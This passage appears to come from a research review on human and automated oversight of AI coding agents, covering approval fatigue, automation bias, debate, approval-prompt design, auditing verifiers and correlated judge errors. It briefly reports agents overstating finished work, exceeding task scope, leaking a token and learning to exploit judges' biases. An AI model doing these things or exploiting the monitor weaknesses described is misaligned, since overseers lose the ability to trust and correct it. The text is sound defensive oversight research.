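| **Yan, approve every action** | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| **Yan, model reviews first** | 7 of 10 | 54% |

People stopped far more bad requests in the two experiments where bad requests were common. The tasks and participants also differed, so frequency may not be the reason. But a reviewer who sees a suspicious request every minute has reason to stay alert, while real users may go weeks without seeing one. The rates from those two experiments are probably too high for everyday use, and 14% may be too low for people guarding their own work. A company that wants to measure its own reviewers' performance would have to plant test cases among their ordinary prompts, as Anthropic did.

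### What developers report

Surveys cover people who have a stake in the code, but they rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

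Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is sensible, but read-only access can also be risky, and nearly all of them (98.1%) were more willing to grant it. An agent that reads a password file makes a leak possible without changing anything on the machine.

An organisation can't assume that its best code reviewers are also its best arbiters, because a person's care in other work is a poor guide to how they handle approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

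In the survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't establish causes, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings about past incidents will make people read prompts. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed in a file, reported fewer approvals without close review for four types of action, including destructive commands.

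In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. They judged that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

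Most of these users had stopped receiving prompts, usually by choice, rather than misjudged one. The reports can't show how often review works, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has no damage to report. But they include cases where reading the prompt carefully wasn't enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

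### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is one of two mechanisms that could make people approve things they should refuse, even when the approval prompt contains the information they need. It comes from repetition, so even someone who distrusts an agent can grow tired of its questions.

Automation bias comes from trust and can affect even the first decision of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. For example, a user might approve a deletion because an agent that seems competent proposed it or a verifier described it as low risk.

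Fatigue and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This requires recording the person's answer before the system gives its own, which Anthropic's study did not do. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but fatigue built up during the session can't explain why the testers missed most commands at the start. Automation bias, old habits or indifference to someone else's code might explain it. Yan's 24 cases, in which people approved actions they had earlier ruled out, come closer to Goddard's measure, although the prompts made no recommendation and people are entitled to change their minds.

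Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Sending people fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but it may make automation bias worse. A person who knows that the verifier has handled hundreds of cases correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, but the cases that need an arbiter are the ones where that trust is least justified. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) similarly concludes, from human-factors research going back to *Ironies of automation* (1983), that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what the machine misses. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

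The strength of automation bias depends on who is deciding. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias. This is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic's 13.6% applies to an engineer changing their own company's database. However, even experts can fail to check when they face a deadline. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing at all.

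### Routine approvals or a few decisions

The best argument for keeping people in routine approvals is that they have information the verifier lacks. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. These developers were mostly comparing the agent's work with a purpose they might never have written down. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it changed others too. The agent's permissions allowed every step, and only the user knew that the extra changes were unwanted.

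Consent is a separate reason to ask a person. If an agent spends someone's money or publishes something in their name, that person's approval filters out errors and also gives the agent the right to act. A model's prediction that the person would approve doesn't give the agent that right, even if the prediction is correct.

Routine approval also leaves a named person accountable for each action, which may make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. And seeing ordinary requests every day should help people recognise unusual ones.

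All of this assumes that the person reads the request. If they approve it unread, the log names someone who neither knew what they were approving nor consented to it. Making an engineer answerable for 200 approvals a day mainly determines who will be blamed. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

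The first reason to reserve people for a few decisions is time. The informed reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 33 seconds per prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes and ten would take less than six. Few developers would accept 55 minutes of reviewing, so the realistic alternative to ten careful reviews is 100 careless ones. A classifier also appears to be much better than a hurried person at noticing plainly dangerous commands, and it doesn't get tired.

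Many routine approvals could also wait until the user can see what the agent changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the actual changes once instead of guessing the effects of each command beforehand. YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the method covers only files, so it can't take back an email or a payment.

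Asking people less often isn't enough to make them good arbiters. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they weren't tired, and a shorter list of prompts didn't help Yan's participants. Asking less often helps only if the person is shown the evidence and the question concerns something they know, such as what they meant or whose work is at risk. Given those conditions, the research favours leaving routine commands in a coding project to the verifier.

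It is weaker for personal assistants, which often ask because they need the user's consent to act on their money, messages or private data. Users still needn't answer every time. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as letting the assistant write to one familiar recipient without asking, while still requiring approval for anyone new.

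## How to narrow a disagreement and put it to a person

An arbiter with half a minute for a case can't reread an agent's whole session. The parties usually agree about most of it, so software can look for the point where they disagree and show the arbiter only that. Computer scientists have an exact method for finding that point when the dispute is about a calculation.

### Halving a disputed calculation

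*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client who hires several servers to run a program too large for the client's own machine. The client wants the right answer even if only one of the servers is honest. A majority vote can't guarantee this, because the dishonest servers may outnumber the honest one. The client also can't run the whole program itself to see which server is right.

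The solution, known as refereed delegation, uses the fact that a program is a sequence of small steps. If two servers start from the same state and finish with different answers, there must be a step that they begin in the same state and end in different ones. A referee, who can be the client, finds it by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch:

1. Each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's state, for the halfway point.
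2. If the fingerprints match, the dispute lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. The referee repeats this until one step remains, runs that step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

A program of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Doubling the program's length adds one round. The fingerprints also stop a server from later substituting a different state, since nobody can feasibly find a second state with the same fingerprint.

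An honest server always wins such a dispute. It agreed to the state before the last step, so that state is correct, and it ran the step correctly. If both servers are dishonest, the referee can still prove that one of them is wrong but may accept the other's wrong answer.

### Verde and the need for reproducible steps

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. A customer who pays another company to train a model can't easily tell whether that company did all the training or planted a backdoor. With Verde, the customer hires at least two companies and compares their results. If the results differ, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step on which the companies disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee runs only that operation, which needs about a hundredth of the computing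 resources that the model does.

Verde splits the disputed stretch into many segments instead of halving it. Each company saves a limited number of checkpoints, because fingerprinting a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds and doing it after every training step would be slow. The companies send all their fingerprints at once, then rerun only the segment where they diverged, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. With 100 checkpoints at a time, a million training steps would take three rounds instead of the 20 that halving would need, and each company would rerun about 1% of the training. However, the checkpoints for an eight-billion-parameter model would fill a few terabytes.

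The method works only if honest companies get results that are identical to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies could disagree, and the referee would wrongly reject one of them.

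To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. Training a one-billion-parameter model with it took 67% longer on one chip and 374% longer on a smaller one, and the library doesn't yet support training across several chips. The customer also pays for the work at least twice. All this still costs far less than a cryptographic proof of correctness, which costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program.

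An AI agent's work is rarely reproducible in this sense. The same model may issue a different command when given the same request again, and the server it queried may have changed. A referee can still recheck the parts that don't depend on the model, such as whether a given version of a program passes its tests. If the server's records show its state at the time, the referee can also recheck which of the fourteen branches in the clean-up example held unmerged work.

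A person can also use halving to find where an agent went wrong. Suppose an agent took 400 steps, the software saved the project after each one, and the user knows the project was fine at the start and broken at the end. If the user always inspects the version saved halfway through the remaining steps, they need at most nine inspections to find a step that broke the project. This method fails if the damage isn't visible when it happens, for example if the agent copies a password into an ordinary-looking file.

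In the branch case, once a query to the server has shown which branches the team has merged, the agent and the verifier disagree only about what the user meant by "clean up". Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that some security decisions depend on facts about the user that the request doesn't contain, so even a perfect model would have to ask the user. They cite experiments in which agents that could ask for clarification were up to 74% more successful at incompletely specified tasks.

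### Debate between AI systems

Other disputes, such as whether a design is safe or a disclosure is adequate, depend on arguments rather than on a test the referee can rerun. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate for such questions in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge should need to assess only that point, not the whole subject.

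Debate resembles refereed delegation in this respect but is less reliable, because a person may misjudge the last disputed argument, whereas a computer can run the last disputed step correctly. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the original paper's experiments, in which debaters revealed information about images to a judge with limited information, and the judge classified the images more accurately as a result.

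*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges, which tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. For example, participants had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. In the main version, each person chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the comparison version, called consultancy, each person questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

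| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

Debate corrected far more people than it misled, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. But the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and finished only a little above it. With groups this small, chance could explain both that small lead and the gap between the two groups' final scores. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Consultancy made people more confident (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) without making them more accurate.

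Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related fact that the debate hadn't covered. These participants got 58.4% right, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the study gives little support to the researchers' claim that the benefit carries over to related questions.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer advantage for debate. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, and could question the AI systems in both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage in final accuracy was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under five points, which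 chance could explain.

Debate seems to help mainly when it gives judges facts they lack. Carro and colleagues note that, in two experiments from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. But in 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. Later work with model judges found smaller or inconsistent benefits when the debaters had no private information.

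Replacing the person with a cheaper model is risky. In the tests where Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

A permission dispute often involves facts that the person lacks, such as who owns a branch, so an exchange between agent and verifier could be useful. But none of these experiments involved permission decisions, and the sessions run by Rahman and colleagues averaged about 11 minutes. A session that long may be reasonable for a database migration, but not for every shell command. If software can look up the disputed fact, it should do so before the exchange begins.

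When a decision is important enough to need several people, Carro and colleagues' results support collecting separate votes rather than holding a meeting. After the experiment, they grouped individual answers into threes and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. When small groups of people discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

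### The clean fork

Once software has narrowed a dispute, it can put what remains to the arbiter as a clean fork, which is one question with a few mutually exclusive options and the consequence of each. One option should be "neither", because all the answers the software offers may be wrong.

In the branch case, a conventional prompt would show the command `git push origin --delete`, fourteen branch names and two buttons marked "Allow" and "Deny". To answer well, the user would have to know that the command affects the shared server and remember which branches the team had merged. A clean fork could look like this, with some invented details:

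| Part | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| **Question** | You asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Did you mean the shared server as well as your laptop? |
| **Option 1: server and laptop** | The agent deletes twelve merged branches from both. Their work stays in the main version, so anyone can recreate them. |
| **Option 2: laptop only** | The agent deletes your copies of those twelve branches. The server doesn't change, and you can download the branches again. |
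| **Option 3: neither** | The agent deletes nothing. You can explain what you meant or what is wrong with this question. |
| **Evidence from the server** | Fourteen branches match. Twelve have no commits missing from the main version. The other two hold 31 unmerged commits by a colleague, and the agent will leave them alone under every option. |
| **The agent's claim** | "Clean up" includes the server. |
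| **The verifier's claim** | The request doesn't mention the server, which other people use. |
| **If you don't answer** | The request expires at 6 p.m. and the agent deletes nothing. |

In this version, the user only has to say what they meant. The facts about the branches come from attested evidence, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent's account of them. The agent's and the verifier's claims are stated separately because either may be wrong. The question excludes the two branches with unfinished work because this user may have no right to delete them.

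The software also has to enforce the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a gate, which controls what can run, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. If the user chooses "laptop only", the software should block deletions on the server for the rest of the task. If it only passed the answer to the agent as a message, the agent could misread it.

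Nobody appears to have tested this complete format. The closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' finding that organised evidence helps people stop unsafe requests. Narrowing a disagreement to a clear choice takes work, so it makes sense only for the few cases where a person's answer matters.

### Why people reject more plans than permission prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which seems to support asking people about larger decisions. Anthropic sees the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

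That may be true, but the figures don't show that the format is the cause. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject the whole plan over one of them. Suppose users object to 3% of steps, whether they see them singly or in a plan, and reject any plan that contains a step they object to. They would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of 16-step plans, even if they read them no more carefully than single requests.

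Most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Plans raise questions of taste and purpose, such as which library to use, so users may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety. A user who asks for a plan before work begins probably wants to change it, whereas a prompt mid-task interrupts someone who wants to continue.

A rejection rate also doesn't show whether people reject the right things. A fair test would randomly present the same harmful action either as a single request or as a step in a plan, and count how often people stopped it. They might stop it less often in the plan, since a harmful step is easy to overlook among fifteen sensible ones.

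### Whether to show a recommendation

A verifier that escalates a case often produces a recommendation too, and an arbiter who reads it first may adopt it without thinking the case through. One remedy is to ask for the arbiter's own judgement before showing the recommendation. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, meaning interruptions that make people think before accepting an answer.

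In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI system's suggestions with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some participants made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a warning when the system was uncertain.

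Taken together, the forcing functions reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, compared with explanations alone, but people still accepted some. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by asking users which they prefer may pick one that lets more errors through.

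Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI system's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The second finding suggests linking each fact in a clean fork to the exact line of the record that supports it, so that a person can check it in seconds.

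Showing people more detail doesn't necessarily make them better judges of advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often participants followed an AI system's advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, though even random overrides will produce a pattern like this if the advice is usually correct.

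A specific question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful.

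In the branch case, the agent's hidden assumption was that "clean up" included the server, and the clean fork turns that assumption into the question. For a high-stakes decision, the software could first show the question and the evidence, record the user's answer, then show the two claims and let the user reconsider. People may resent the extra step, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. But recording the first answer lets a company measure automation bias in the way Goddard and colleagues proposed.

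### Whoever writes the question can steer the answer

The main objection to giving the arbiter a simple choice is that somebody has to decide which facts and options to include. "Delete fourteen stale branches to finish the clean-up?" and "Delete a colleague's unfinished work while they are on leave?" could describe the same command. Neither is an outright lie, but most people would probably approve the first and refuse the second. Although a raw command is hard to read, its wording doesn't favor either answer.

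The consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues suggest how much a one-sided account can affect people's judgment. People's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the AI adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. About half of the people who were right at first gave up their correct answer when the adviser argued the opposite. These advisers were trying to persuade, which a summary shouldn't do, so the figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary summary.

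An agent can mislead people without intending to. If it wrongly assumes that the server belongs to the project, it will leave out the colleague, who seems irrelevant. Training could make the problem worse. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases, and they cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker model judge did this. An agent trained to win people's approval could similarly learn which descriptions get approved.

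One safeguard is to keep the agent from writing the summary alone. Software can fill in the facts from attested evidence using a fixed template, while the agent and the verifier each write a short, labelled claim of the same maximum length. A second model could draft the question, but if it shares the agent's blind spots, it may leave out the same fact. Approval software could also vary the order of the claims, because earlier research found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. For that reason, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and presented each debate in both orders.

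The arbiter should also be able to open the raw record, including the exact command, the full list of branches and the user's original words. A person who doubts the summary can then check it, and someone investigating a mistake later can tell whether the summary was misleading. Few people will read the record every time, and someone with 30 seconds can't. It should open at the relevant place, since a link to a 400-step log is little help.

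"Neither" lets the arbiter reject the framing. In the example, the software left out the option of deleting all fourteen branches because two belong to a colleague. If the colleague had already agreed to the deletion, that omission would be a mistake, and the user could say so by choosing "neither". The option has to be as easy to choose as the others, and the action must remain on hold while someone rewrites the question. If people choose it often, the software is probably presenting the wrong questions.

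These safeguards make a slanted question easier to notice, but they can't make any wording neutral. A company can measure how much its wording matters by writing two accurate versions of the question in each of a set of past cases and showing each version to a different group of reviewers. If the two groups often give different answers, the wording is changing some of the decisions, and arbiters should see both versions before they choose.

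## Who checks the verifier

Most actions never reach an arbiter because the verifier has already allowed them, so someone has to find out how often it allows an action it shouldn't. One approach is to add a second verifier that reviews the first. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a "Judge the Judge" layer, in which one model reviews the decisions of other model judges. But the second verifier can be wrong too, so its operator would need a third to check it and a fourth to check the third.

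Adding more verifiers can't end this regress, because each new one has its own unknown error rate. Ending it takes evidence other than another model's opinion. An operator can run the action and inspect the result, ask people to label a sample of decisions, hire outside testers, or wait for the consequences. All of these can mislead, but they tend to fail for different reasons than the verifier does, so they can expose errors that a similar model would repeat.

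### Running the action and watching what follows

Test results can contradict what an agent claims about its own work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted its work as finished in every trial, though an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

The same idea applies to permission decisions. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Depending on a file in the project, this command could delete temporary files or the source code and its history. A verifier that reads only the command can't determine which it will delete.

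*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to open. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

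In 102 tasks that hid destructive code inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, the rates were 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of the others. Wu and colleagues tested their own system and ran each task once. One of the six existing systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but its classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

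Caper still relies on a model to judge whether the user wanted the effects. Like the YoloFS file system, Caper can't undo effects outside the workspace, so the network stays off. Tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues had to revise SABER's scoring because it counted some harmless outcomes as harmful.

Consequences that appear later are harder to dispute. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. A complaint, a restored file or a reversed payment can also show that a verifier allowed something it should have stopped. However, this evidence arrives after the damage, and some damage goes unnoticed. It also can't be used to identify false alarms, because a blocked action has no consequences to observe.

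### Finding misses among allowed actions

An organisation that reviews only blocked or escalated cases can find false alarms but not misses, because nobody reviews the actions the verifier allowed. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the looser setting stopped 22 actions and allowed eight harmful ones. Someone who reviewed all 22 would learn that ten were false alarms, but could not tell whether the verifier had missed no harmful actions, eight or 100.

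A count of blocks is weak evidence that a verifier works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block. It presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but a classifier that blocked only harmless actions could produce the same figure.

To find misses, someone has to audit a random sample of the allowed actions. In the example, the verifier allowed 978 actions. An auditor who checked a random half of them would find four of the eight misses on average and could double that number to estimate the total. Since the verifier caught 12 harmful actions, the estimated miss rate would be 8 out of 20, or 40%.

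Auditing a sample of the actions a verifier allowed becomes difficult when harm is rare. If one allowed action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no harmful actions. The auditor would usually find nothing, whether that rate was one in 10,000 or zero.

Finding no harmful actions still limits how high their rate could be. If a share *p* of allowed actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. At any higher rate, the review would find at least one harmful action more than 95% of the time.

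| Allowed actions audited | Chance of finding none if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Upper bound on the rate if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 90% | 0.3% (1 in 333) |
| **10,000** | 37% | 0.03% (1 in 3,333) |
| **30,000** | 5% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful action. If the auditor recognises only a share *h*, the bound rises to 3/(*nh*). Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If auditors did no better, 1,000 audits without a finding would show only that the rate was below about 2.2%, rather than below 0.3%. Auditors therefore need more time and evidence than someone answering a prompt.

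Auditors can also mistake harmless actions for harmful ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who makes this mistake on 1% of harmless actions would report about 100 false misses for every real one. A second person should examine each reported miss before anyone counts it.

When an audit does find misses, the sample size determines how precise the estimated miss rate is. Anthropic's classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A common method produces this interval by keeping every true rate for which the observed count lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count. For *n* actions and a true miss rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Nine is about 1.96 standard deviations above the expected count at a true rate of 9.4% (expected count 4.9, standard deviation 2.1) and about 1.96 below it at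 29.7% (expected count 15.5, standard deviation 3.3). With 90 misses in 520 actions, the interval would run from about 14% to 21%.

### Sampling more where harm would be greatest

Most teams can't audit 30,000 actions, but they can choose which ones to audit. Suppose a verifier allows a million actions a month and 100 of them are harmful. Half the harmful ones are among 10,000 deletions, payments and changes to shared systems, and the other half are spread over the remaining 990,000 actions. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include a harmful action only about one time in ten. An auditor could instead sample 800 from the risky group and 200 from the rest.

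| Group | Allowed | Harmful | Audited | Expected findings | Allowed actions per audited case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 10,000 | 50 | 800 | 4 | 12.5 |
| **Other** | 990,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.01 | 4,950 |

An auditor using this sample would find at least one harmful action about 98% of the time. The auditor has to weight the findings because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of risky actions than the full set does. Four findings in the risky group represent about 50 harmful actions (4 × 12.5). Reporting them as four in 1,000 would make the overall rate look 40 times higher than it is.

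An auditor learns very little about the other group from the sample. Finding no harmful actions in 200 cases would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or almost 15,000 harmful actions. This is acceptable only if mistakes in that group are easy to reverse. But an auditor who never sampled that group wouldn't discover that the team had wrongly put a dangerous type of action in it.

### Planting test cases

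Even a well-designed audit finds few harmful actions, so it can't measure the miss rate precisely. A team can get more examples by planting known harmful actions among ordinary ones, then count how many the verifier stops. The team must make sure a missed test case does no damage, as Anthropic did in its study of testers.

Planted cases should include harmless ones, or a verifier could score perfectly by blocking everything. Wu and colleagues gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a "safe twin", with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. Verifiers that relied on text tended to block both a dangerous command and its twin. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, whereas observing the effects reduced both. Matched pairs like these show whether a verifier is responding to what an action does or only to how it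 looks.

The main weakness of planted cases is that they test the verifier only on dangers somebody thought of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also shows why the number of planted defects matters. If 2% of cases are defective, a natural sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted defects, one miss would change it by only 2.5 points, but the mix of cases would no longer resemble normal use, so the team would have to weight the results.

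The way a test presents an action can also change the result. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were less likely to report a risky action when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when someone presented it in a new one. Telling the model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause this effect. A test that presents fixed examples in a new conversation can therefore overstate the performance of a verifier that, in use, judges actions from its own conversation. The simplest remedy is to run the verifier in a separate conversation, even if it is the same model as the agent.

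### Errors that model judges share

A company may still need this auditing after buying a second verifier from another developer, because research on model judges shows that their mistakes are far from independent. If they were independent, two judges that were each wrong on 8% of cases would both be wrong on only 0.64%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points across two sets of questions. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines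 AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors). They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's own models, so changing developer made no measurable difference.

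A common formula treats *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For GPT, Claude and Grok, whose average correlation is 0.56, this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt outperformed every individual judge, even though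 it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

The study with GPT, Claude and Grok also found that a leading model and a smaller open model share few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. The table shows the effect for a first judge that is wrong 8% of the time, calculated from the study's accuracies and correlations.

| Second judge | First judge's errors it would catch | First judge's correct answers it would dispute |
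|---|---|---|
| **Equally accurate, independent errors** | 92% | 8% |
| **Equally accurate, correlation 0.56** | 40% | 4% |
| **66% accurate, correlation 0.07** | 55% | 33% |

The weaker judge would catch more of the first judge's errors than a second leading model would, but it would also dispute a third of the correct answers. If every disagreement went to a person, that person would soon develop approval fatigue. These figures come from comparing responses rather than judging permissions, and the judges' errors could be more or less correlated when they assess agents' actions.

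### Judges that favour similar models

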